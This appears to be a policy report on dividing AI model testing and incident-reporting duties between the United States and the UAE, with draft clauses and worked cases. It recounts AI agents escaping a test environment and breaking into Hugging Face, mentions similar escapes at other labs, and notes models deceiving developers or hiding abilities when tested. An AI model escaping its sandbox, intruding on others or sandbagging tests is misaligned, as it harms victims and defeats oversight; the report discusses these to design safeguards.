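Model 1 appeals to governments that want to keep control of the data exchange, and one version also gives them American data in return. *FATCA Model 2 Agreement Released* says Model 2 was for countries such as Switzerland and Japan, where domestic law or administration might make Model 1 difficult. Swiss banks send account details directly to the IRS if the client consents, according to SIF, Switzerland's state secretariat for international finance.

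Switzerland supplied data under Model 2 without getting any back, so in June 2024 it signed a Model 1 agreement that will make the exchange mutual, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and United States agree on mutual exchange of financial account data* (2024). The government first expected the switch to take effect in 2027, but SIF now gives January 1, 2028, as the earliest date. Governments should choose their reporting route for AI carefully, because changing it later can take years.

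The UAE chose Model 1 for FATCA in 2015, so it has already agreed to collect reports under its own law and forward them to Washington. For AI incidents, the same arrangement would let Emirati officials remove a ministry's confidential files before forwarding a report, so OpenAI wouldn't have to break either country's law.

But banks' tax reports give the same few facts about each account once a year, and a delay of months does little harm. An incident report may concern an attack that is still going on. Model 1 would therefore be too slow for urgent warnings, and too easy to block when the failure was at G42, unless a short notice also went directly to the United States.

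The host's law should let the company send the notice without asking the customer. Copying Model 2's consent rule would be a mistake, because a customer who used a model to attack a hospital would not agree to the notice.

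## Writing the testing duty

Aviation, nuclear power and banking all work better when one party is clearly responsible for each duty. For testing, that party should be the model developer, which has the model before anyone else does. The rule still has to specify when the developer must test, who checks its work and what happens after a bad result.

### When the duty starts

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, and the American state laws and the EU's AI Act already use it. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, and a cloud operator can check the total afterward. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can plan a run to finish just under the threshold, and further training that uses little compute can change a model's capabilities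 without crossing it.

A testing rule based on measured ability would track the actual danger more closely. For example, the rule could require a full test of any model that solves a certain share of standard hacking exercises. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies. Developers could solve most of this problem by running a short screening test on every model above a fairly low compute threshold. The score that triggers a full test has to be public, or a developer in Abu Dhabi won't know whether its model needs one.

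The drafter also has to choose a deadline for testing. Public release is easy to identify because the company announces it, but a developer can supply a model to an Emirati ministry without releasing anything to the public. A rule based on public release would not have covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

A model's first internal use often comes before its sale, when developers put it to work on their own code and research. By then a thief could already steal the weights, or the model could do damage inside the company's network. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the US government to have visibility into the frontier models developers use internally. Developers could fairly object that they try out many unfinished versions and can't run weeks of tests on each.

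A reasonable compromise is to require the screening test before a model does real work inside the company and the full test before anyone outside can use it. "Outside" should include ministries, selected partners and the developer's own affiliates.

### Where the developer trained the model

If a developer trains a model in California and only serves it in Abu Dhabi, the data center's location matters little for testing. The weights are the same in both places, so a second full test in the UAE would mostly repeat the first.

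But the filters and settings around the model may differ. A filter that catches a dangerous request in English might miss it in Gulf Arabic. A few days of local checks should be enough to find such problems.

Location matters a great deal when the developer trains the model on site. The only copy of the weights may then be in the UAE, which American and British testers can't enter without permission. OpenAI could give testers in Washington remote access, and the US government could order it to, but an Emirati developer could refuse. People at the site could also be using the model before any foreign authority knew it existed.

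When a model is trained on site, the host can also require notice before the run begins and ask for tests of partly trained versions, which it can't do with imported models. If a partly trained version is already good at hacking, the developer can tighten security before the model improves further.

### Who runs the tests

The developer should run the full set of tests, since it has the staff and a version of the model without safeguards. But it also earns money from the release, so somebody else should repeat the most important tests.

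One candidate is a small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements also allow tests in classified facilities.

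These agreements are voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's current mandate is to be the industry's main contact for testing, make voluntary agreements and help write guidelines. That mandate does not include the power to demand a model from a developer.

A home government has advantages in testing for hacking and biological weapons risks. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, specialists in defending against such weapons, and secure computers, and that no private company can match these resources.

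But CAISSI gets only $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the government had also asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. An Emirati regulator that relied on CAISSI would be trusting results it couldn't read, from a body whose independence some Americans doubt.

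Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget. The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the British institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The EU's AI Office, which can legally demand access to models, offers some evidence for this. Developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defense think tank.

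The UAE should therefore keep its testers in a separate office from the officials who impose fines. It could start with a small team that checks Arabic safeguards and models trained on site. Other countries are also building institutes, and Germany recently established one, according to LawAI.

Neither the American institute, CAISI, nor its British counterpart appears to have published a test of a model developed in the Gulf. The testing agreements CAISI has announced so far are all with American companies. It wouldn't have needed an agreement to test the UAE's Falcon models, because their weights are public. It tested China's DeepSeek models without one in 2025. Testing a model that G42 kept private would require G42's cooperation.

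Private auditors are the remaining option, and American developers have just agreed to use them. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company will hire an independent auditor to assess its internal controls and set up a board committee to read the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). No Gulf company is among the signatories.

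Like the audits in Illinois, these would check a company's procedures more than its models. The choice of auditor is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies pick. A vendor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must approve private auditors and keep the power to act when they fail. In the UAE, the regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list and bill the developer.

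For now, the British institute or an approved private auditor would probably be the best outside tester, with an Emirati team doing the local checks. Britain has no obligation to test models for the UAE, so the UAE would need to negotiate an agreement. CAISI could also do the outside testing if it started sharing its results.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US government also has a newer testing program under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He told several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted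 partners".

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Outsiders know very little about how the program works. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies can see it. In September, the administration reached an agreement about the documents with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

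The NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. Liu proposes giving that job to federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money.

Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a lot to the UAE because, if sharing is forbidden, OpenAI couldn't let British or Emirati testers see a model during the American review, so they would start a month late.

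The order refers to "AI developers" without limiting them by nationality or by where they train models. OpenAI could therefore submit a model it trained in Abu Dhabi, and G42 could probably submit one of its own. But neither would have to, and every participant the AI Now Institute names is American.

The framework applies to closed models and doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The order's threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology might never be covered.

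The program is less voluntary than it sounds. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the program as a licensing system in practice.

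A Gulf rule shouldn't use the American definition of a covered model, since neither Emirati officials nor most developers can read it. The UAE could still accept an American test result as evidence if the US government let the developer share it.

### What the host may learn

Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, but only when its safeguards are off. Their full report would include their questions and the model's answers, so every copy would contain some of the instructions for growing the virus. But the UAE needs to know something about the result to decide sensibly whether its ministries should use the model.

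The rule can give each party only the part it needs.

| Recipient | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Cloud operator | A certificate with the model's version, the tester and the date |
| Host regulator | The certificate and a summary of the dangerous abilities, the strength of the safeguards and any conditions for safe use |
| A few vetted specialists from the host | Access to the detailed hacking results in a secure room, without copies |
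| Developer and outside tester | The full report |

The host should get more detail about hacking than about biology. If the model finds a flaw in software that Emirati hospitals use, the hospitals need to know about it to fix it. The exact steps for growing a virus would do much less to help a hospital protect its patients.

If Emirati officials learn from test results that a model is excellent at breaking into networks, their intelligence service may want the version without safeguards. G42 might want to know how a competitor achieved that ability. The agreement should limit use of the results to safety work and keep them from anyone who develops models for G42 or the government.

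If CAISI tests a model in a classified facility, the developer may have nothing it can legally show Abu Dhabi. The rule should therefore require an unclassified certificate, and if the American testers won't issue one, the developer should have to use another approved tester.

### Recognizing each other's tests

Chemical regulation offers a good model for sharing test results. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted safety data from each other's laboratories if those laboratories followed agreed methods and standards. Companies therefore avoid repeating tests, but each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

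The UAE could accept British results for an OpenAI model in the same way, if those results covered the version offered in Abu Dhabi. Britain could later accept results from an Emirati institute for Falcon. The American and British institutes already have some practical experience, having jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The international agency that Belfield proposed for certifying countries' AI rules could also check the quality of their testers.

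Countries first need to agree on testing methods. On November 24, 2026, CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it. To measure uplift, researchers might give two groups of beginners the same laboratory task and let only one group use the model. The UAE could adopt the final method so that American and Emirati results are comparable.

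The UAE should recognize testers from more than one country. After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that having only one option was never a good idea, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. His warning about models also applies to testers.

### Who can order a delay

The host regulator should be able to delay a model's use in its own country. The developer's home government should be able to delay the model everywhere, at least if the developer is American. In both cases, the developer should carry out the order, and the cloud operator should block access if the developer doesn't act within a day.

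*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order for an open model has to come before the developer publishes the weights.

Each government also needs legal authority for the testing duty. The UAE can put that authority in its data center licenses. In the United States, mandatory approval before release would have to be based on an existing or new statute, according to Just Security. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, but that was a strained use of the law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

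A model that passes its tests may still need to be shut off later, because users may find a weakness that the testers missed. The Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 three days after release, although two governments had reviewed it. A regulator that gives such an order should have to show the developer its evidence. According to CEPA, Anthropic said it had received no technical details. Without them, a developer will find it hard to fix the problem or challenge the order.

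The length of a delay should depend on the reason for it. If a test is missing, the model should stay off until the developer supplies it. If the regulator disagrees with an approved tester, 30 days is long enough to get a second opinion, and a court should have to approve any extension.

### A model clause

The UAE could put the following clause into a federal statute and into each data center's license. The United States could place the same duties on American developers in its own law. The numbers in the clause are starting points for negotiation.

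1. **Screening.** The developer must run the regulator's published screening test on any model whose training, including later training, used more than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator may also require screening of a smaller model if it has evidence of danger.
2. **Full test.** If the model scores above the published limit, the developer must test it for dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with biological weapons, with its safeguards off and on. The regulator will choose an approved tester from any recognized country to repeat the most important tests. The developer must give this tester a version without safeguards and enough time and computing capacity.
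3. **Timing.** The developer must finish the screening before anyone in the UAE uses the model for real work, and the full test before anyone outside the company uses it there. Anyone planning to train a model above 10^25 FLOP in the UAE must notify the regulator 30 days in advance.
4. **Primary bearer.** The developer answers for the tests, even if it pays someone else to run them. Companies that develop a model together must name one of them. If the developer has no legal representative in the UAE, whoever first offers the model to customers there takes on its duties. If nobody offers it, a customer that installs it takes them on.
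5. **Backstop.** The cloud operator must ask every large tenant which models it will run, and refuse any model that lacks a required certificate. If it hosts one anyway, it must suspend the model and pay for the missing test. Where the operator is also the developer, the regulator must arrange the test at the company's expense.
6. **Changes.** Anyone who removes a model's safeguards, or retrains it in a way that could add dangerous abilities, must test the new version before using it.
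7. **Results.** The outside tester must send a certificate to the operator and a summary to the regulator. Nobody may use either for purposes other than safety.
8. **Delay.** The regulator may suspend a model in the UAE if a test is missing or shows a danger that the safeguards don't control. It must give written reasons. The developer must carry out the order within a day, and the operator must do so if the developer fails. Either may appeal to a court.
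9. **Existing models.** Developers have 90 days to test models already in use.

### How the clause could fail

- **The tester sees too little.** The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it, as RUSI points out. If a developer provides only the public version, the tester will learn about the filters and not about the model behind them.
- **The certificate belongs to another version.** Developers change their models often, so the certificate should include a digital fingerprint of the weights. The developer could rerun the screening after a small update and repeat the full test only if the score rose.
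- **The model hides its ability.** Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. The outside tester should therefore be free to retrain a copy to bring out what it can do.
- **The government exempts itself.** A ministry may want to keep a security project secret, and the models in such projects could be the most dangerous ones. The rule can restrict who reads the results without excusing the test.
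- **The regulator falls behind.** If 20 models arrive in a month and the office has five testers, it will either hold up harmless models or sign whatever it receives. Fees that rise with the number of models would help it hire.
- **The numbers get old.** The regulator should be able to change the compute threshold and the screening test each year without a new statute.

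## Writing the incident reporting duty

None of the three American state laws on frontier models would require OpenAI to report the theft of a model's weights from a data center in Abu Dhabi if the thieves hadn't yet used them to hurt anyone. This will still be true after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. A reporting rule for the Gulf therefore has to start with a better definition of an incident.

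### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
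- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same list. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, and the specific deadlines come from the European Commission's voluntary code of practice (2025).

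| Rule | What counts | Deadline and recipient | Weights stolen in Abu Dhabi, nobody hurt | Hospital attack that a person directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days after discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | Outside | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes it happened, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Outside | Outside |
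| Illinois SB 315 | Same | 72 hours after reasonable belief, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act and code | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, to the AI Office | Covered, 5 days | Covered, 2 or 5 days |

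All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't help the hospital even if patients were in danger.

The condition that someone must be hurt makes little sense for stolen weights. A thief might keep a model for months before using it, and the reporting deadline would then start long after a report could have helped. The whistleblower section of the same California law uses a wider definition, which also covers a theft that only damages property.

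The European code explicitly covers the theft of weights and sets no limit on where it takes place. But the duty falls on developers that offer their models in the EU. Like the state laws, it wouldn't require Oracle to tell any authority about a break-in it discovered at its own data center, and it wouldn't require anyone to notify Abu Dhabi.

New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader definition in 2025 but has since replaced that version. The definition covered the theft or escape of weights, the critical failure of a control, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An incident didn't have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

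The old definition is a better starting point for the Gulf, although "demonstrable evidence" leaves a developer a lot of room to decide that nothing happened. A definition that counted every attempt to trick a model would be too broad, because OpenAI might have to file thousands of reports a day. The rule should count a safeguard failure only if the model gave someone real help toward grave harm, and let developers combine similar cases in one report, as the European code does.

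The reporting duty should also cover near misses, which the European code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the code, developers provide data on near misses only as part of a report on an actual incident, so a developer that has had only near misses has no report to file.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI realized, days later, that its own agents were responsible.

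The main activity on Hugging Face's systems took place from July 11 to 13. On July 16, the company announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement. It didn't yet know which model had powered the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to notice unexpected behavior in one of its tests. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

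OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but by then the victim had known about the attack for about a week. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement would not shorten that delay. OpenAI has acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

An incident office could have helped by asking every frontier developer to check its records against the details of the attack. Only a few companies make frontier models, so this would have taken a handful of emails. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by July 16, OpenAI might have made the connection the next day.

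No state law required OpenAI's disclosure. At a hearing on August 10, an official in California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and SB 53 didn't require those disclosures either. OpenAI then asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York's 2025 definition would probably have covered the case, because the agents acted on their own and showed they could break into another company.

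The first public account also needed corrections. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face added findings about customer content on July 27 and corrected its account of third parties' roles on July 30. If a rule punished every error in a first notice, companies would wait two weeks to send one. The three state laws sensibly let developers file an amended report.

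### After the attacks on Gulf data centers

The March 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were physical and no model failed, so they test only how quickly and accurately the reporting chain gets news from a damaged site to the people who need it.

Customers in the UAE and Bahrain began reporting outages on March 1. AWS said on its status page that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire, but Amazon didn't confirm an attack, according to 404 Media. The fire department had cut the power, and AWS was waiting for permission to restore it. Local emergency services therefore knew about the damage while customers were still guessing what had happened.

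AWS first attributed the damage to drones at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on March 2, almost 36 hours after the impact, in a post quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

On March 5, a Thai cybersecurity agency introduced an error while summarizing a public statement about the damage. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East Disrupt* (2026) first counted three damaged data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, then gave the correct UAE figure, two, a few lines later.

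Later that month, drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again. Reuters reported it first, and on March 24 the AWS status page still showed an update from March 3, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Amazon confirmed the disruption and urged customers to move their work elsewhere but didn't confirm whether its buildings were directly damaged, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

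A 36-hour delay is understandable in a war, when a company may not know what caused the damage. But AWS's customers could at least see that their services had stopped. After a theft of weights, the original model keeps working normally and no customer complains, so the operator or the developer has to report the theft.

### Who tells whom

If someone breaks into Stargate UAE, Oracle should tell OpenAI first, because OpenAI knows which files matter and can replace its passwords and keys. OpenAI should then tell an authority in the United States, which should tell the UAE. This reverses the UAE's route for American tax reports, which go through the host government first.

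The second link needs a single American office that is staffed at night. For now, compulsory reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which has a confidential filing channel. New York and Illinois will add three more recipients in January. When it is 2 a.m. in Abu Dhabi, it is 5 or 6 p.m. in Washington, and an ordinary office may be about to close.

The link from the American authority to the UAE is the weakest. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but its law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include the UAE, but it doesn't have to. An agreement between the two countries should require the American authority to pass reports to the UAE.

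The host government will sometimes learn of an incident first, for example if Emirati police arrest a data center technician with a stolen drive or a ministry notices its model doing something strange. The UAE regulator should then notify the operator, the developer and the American authority together. If it doesn't know whose model is involved, it should ask every developer with a model in the country. The agreement should also require the UAE to return any stolen weights it recovers, since its intelligence service might be tempted to keep a copy.

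Each recipient of an incident report should confirm receipt within an hour, whether the report is going up or down the chain. If the sender gets no confirmation, it should contact the next party in the chain directly.

### A stolen model, hour by hour

Suppose Oracle's monitoring system flags a large data transfer out of OpenAI's machines in Abu Dhabi. The transfer can take less than two minutes, so the stolen copy of the model is probably gone before anyone reads the alert. A quick report can still help OpenAI lock the thief out, let police secure the building, and warn others that somebody may have a model without safeguards.

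The timeline below uses guesses for how long each step takes: two hours for Oracle to decide that the transfer looks like theft, six for OpenAI to confirm it, one for a company to send a notice, and four for a government office to pass one on. Other guesses would give a similar order of events. Under host-led reporting, the UAE regulator collects the facts and informs Washington. Under operator-led reporting, Oracle collects the facts and informs both governments. Under developer-led reporting, Oracle informs OpenAI, OpenAI informs Washington, and Washington informs Abu Dhabi.

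| Hour | Host-led | Operator-led | Developer-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alert at Oracle | Alert at Oracle | Alert at Oracle |
| 2 | Oracle suspects theft | Oracle suspects theft | Oracle suspects theft |
| 3 | UAE hears from Oracle | OpenAI hears from Oracle | OpenAI hears from Oracle |
| 7 | OpenAI hears from the UAE | | |
| 9 | | OpenAI confirms the theft | OpenAI confirms the theft |
| 10 | | Oracle gets the confirmation | United States hears from OpenAI |
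| 11 | | Both governments hear from Oracle | |
| 13 | OpenAI confirms the theft | | |
| 14 | UAE gets the confirmation | | UAE hears from the United States |
| 18 | United States hears from the UAE | | |
| Handovers | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A handover is one party passing the news to another. Developer-led reporting needs the fewest handovers, but the UAE learns of the theft last, even though only its police can search the building. Host-led reporting gets the police there early but delays OpenAI by four hours, when it could have been changing its keys. Operator-led reporting informs both governments soonest after the theft is certain, but Oracle has to report facts that only OpenAI can check.

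Legal deadlines could make these delays much longer. If each of the three handovers in the developer-led chain took the full 72 hours that New York allows, the UAE might not hear about an incident for nine days. If each took the 15 days that California allows, the wait would be 45 days, and OpenAI's default logs of past requests would have expired by then.

Oracle would do better to send the same short notice to OpenAI and both governments at hour 3. OpenAI would then send its confirmation to both governments at hour 10. That takes five messages, but nobody has to wait for someone else to forward the news.

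The drawback is false alarms. The transfer might be OpenAI moving its own model to another data center, in which case two governments would have woken their staff for nothing. OpenAI can prevent most false alarms by telling Oracle about large transfers in advance, and Oracle should be able to withdraw a notice without a penalty.

If a thief logs in with an OpenAI employee's password, Oracle may not detect it, so OpenAI should send the first notice. Sending a copy to Washington matters most at a cluster that G42 runs, because the UAE would be overseeing its own company.

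### Why companies and governments stay silent

Security is sometimes a good reason for secrecy. After a drone strike, an attacker can use a detailed damage report to choose the next target, and a description of how someone got around a model's safeguards helps others do the same. The usual remedy is to protect reports from public disclosure. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting with California in 2027. New York's exemption also covers reports its office passes to another government body, but a state law can't bind officials in Abu Dhabi. The agreement would have to protect reports there, and the first notice should leave out the method of attack.

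A company may also fear that its notice will become evidence in a lawsuit. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, questions whether this will hold in practice. A Gulf rule could strengthen this protection by barring courts from using the notice itself to prove fault. The hospital's lawyers would still need access to the underlying logs, because otherwise companies could use the protection to hide evidence.

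Host laws on disclosure are harder to deal with, because an employee in Abu Dhabi who sends government data abroad may face prison. A very short first notice can avoid most of this problem. California's form covers the date of the event, why it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of that requires sending a ministry's files. Emirati law should expressly permit such a notice.

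Parallel duties also help, because the company doesn't have to choose which government to tell. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires that, if New York accepts reports made under a federal standard, developers send the state a copy at the same time as they send the original to federal authorities. The UAE and the United States could each use the same wording to require copies of reports sent to the other.

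The remaining reason is embarrassment, probably the most common and the least defensible. A company that has just promised a ministry excellent security won't want to announce a theft. The standard remedy is a penalty for late notice, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer, and a single fine gives a company that is already late little reason to hurry. New York charges $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement but has no daily fine for a late incident report.

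A fine that grows each day would be better, but after a month of silence the company would owe so much that it might decide never to report. The rule should therefore reduce the fine for a company that reports an incident before anyone else reveals it. Other people should be able to report incidents too. California accepts reports from the public, and the European code asks developers to tell users and other companies how to report them.

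### A reporting clause

The UAE could put this clause beside the testing clause in its statute and data center licenses, and the United States could put matching duties on American companies. The clause would cover any frontier model that runs in the UAE or whose weights are stored there.

1. An incident is a theft of weights or unauthorized access to them, a safeguard failure that gives someone real help toward grave harm, or a model acting outside the limits its developer set, including during tests. Nobody has to be hurt. Near misses count, but power cuts and physical damage don't, unless they expose the weights or disable a safeguard.
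2. The cloud operator must report break-ins at its buildings and network, and incidents involving open models that it offers as a service. The developer must report other incidents involving its models. Whoever first offers a foreign developer's model in the UAE takes on this duty if the developer has no representative there. If the responsible company hasn't reported within a day, any other company that knows of the incident must do so.
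3. The first notice is due within four hours of a reasonable suspicion that someone has stolen weights or that an attack is still going on, and within 24 hours for other incidents. Near misses can go in a monthly report. The company must send the notice to the UAE regulator, the developer's home authority and the other companies involved at the same time.
4. The notice must name the model if the sender knows it, give the time and type of incident, and provide a contact who is available day and night. It must not include customer data, and the company doesn't need the customer's consent to send it.
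5. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, with weekly updates until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies may correct honest mistakes without a penalty.
6. From the first notice, the operator and the developer must keep all relevant logs until the regulator releases them.
7. A government that learns of an incident first must notify the other government and the companies by the same deadlines. If nobody knows whose model was involved, the regulator must ask every developer with a model in the country to check its records within a day.
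8. The fine for a late notice rises daily, up to a percentage of the company's revenue. The regulator must halve it if the company comes forward before anyone else reports the incident.

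## Checking an allocation for gaps: four worked cases

A drafter can find most of the holes in a rule by inventing an incident and asking who would have had to do what. Suppose a model running in the UAE breaks into a German hospital's network, or helps a person do it, and nobody had tested the model for that ability. Much depends on who made the model and who runs the machines, so the drafter should try several versions:

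1. OpenAI serves its own model from machines that Oracle runs in Abu Dhabi.
2. G42 trains a frontier model on chips approved for it and runs the model itself.
3. A Brazilian software company rents machines from Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, installs a Chinese open model and removes its safeguards.
4. An Emirati ministry buys its own chips and runs a Chinese open model on them in its own building.

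For each version, the drafter should ask who had to test the model, who would find out about the attack first, who had to report it, and whom a government could penalize.

The table compares three rules, each of which assigns both duties to one kind of party. The host-only rule binds the UAE through a promise to the US government, while the operator-only and developer-only rules bind American companies through American law. A blank cell means the rule binds nobody.

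| Case | Who probably knows first | Host-only rule | Operator-only rule | Developer-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI's model on Oracle's machines | OpenAI | The UAE must have it tested and report; it risks losing chips | Oracle must get a test report and report the attack; it risks a fine | OpenAI must test and report; it risks a fine |
| 2. G42's own model | G42 | The UAE, as above | | |
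| 3. Altered open model at Core42 | The hospital | The UAE, as above | | |
| 4. The ministry's own machines | The ministry or the hospital | The UAE, as above, but for its own ministry | | |

### The blank cells

All three rules cover OpenAI's model, but not equally well. Oracle can't see what OpenAI's customers ask for, so under the operator-only rule it would probably hear about the attack from OpenAI, which would have no duty to tell Oracle. If all three rules applied at once, the US government might receive three reports with different start times and have to work out that they described one attack. The companies should therefore share an incident number.

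Both cells are blank for G42's model because G42 isn't an American company. If it sold the model in California or Germany, the laws there might fill part of the gap, but they wouldn't if it sold only to Gulf customers. If G42 became an American company by April 2027, as the July export rule calls for, its name would go in both cells. It would then test the model as the developer and, as the operator, check whether it had done that testing.

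Microsoft's agreement with G42 probably wouldn't help either, because it seems to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft itself runs inside G42's data centers (Chavez, 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). New chip purchases won't come with safety terms, since Leber and colleagues report that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments.

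The Brazilian company's case has blanks because Core42 isn't an American operator and the model's developer is Chinese. If the developer were American, a well-written law would have required it to test what the model could do without its safeguards before publishing the weights. That would fill half the cell, because the developer still wouldn't know about the attack and so couldn't report it. Brazil has authority over its own company but may have no testing law to apply. If the tenant's parent company were Chinese, the November 2026 rule on renting chips might require a license, but not a test.

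The ministry's case involves no American company except the one that sold the chips. The July rule lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a license, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have no license application to attach a condition to. The ministry might still need a license in two limited circumstances. The rule's text in the Federal Register keeps separate license requirements for certain dangerous uses and users, which could apply if the ministry wanted the chips for work on biological weapons. The agencies' approval also doesn't extend to their contractors, which could matter if the ministry hired an unlisted company to run the machines.

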